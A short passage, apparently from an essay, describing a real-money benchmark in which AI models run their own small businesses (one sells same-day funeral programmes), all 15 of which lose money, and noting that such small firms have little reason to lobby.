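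Tests with real money avoid part of the problem. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit in the real world. One sells funeral programmes printed the same day. The page lists 15 businesses, all of them losing money. Together they had made 12 sales and lost $2,742. Among listed companies, mainly the large ones lobby, and businesses this small have very little to gain from a change in the law.
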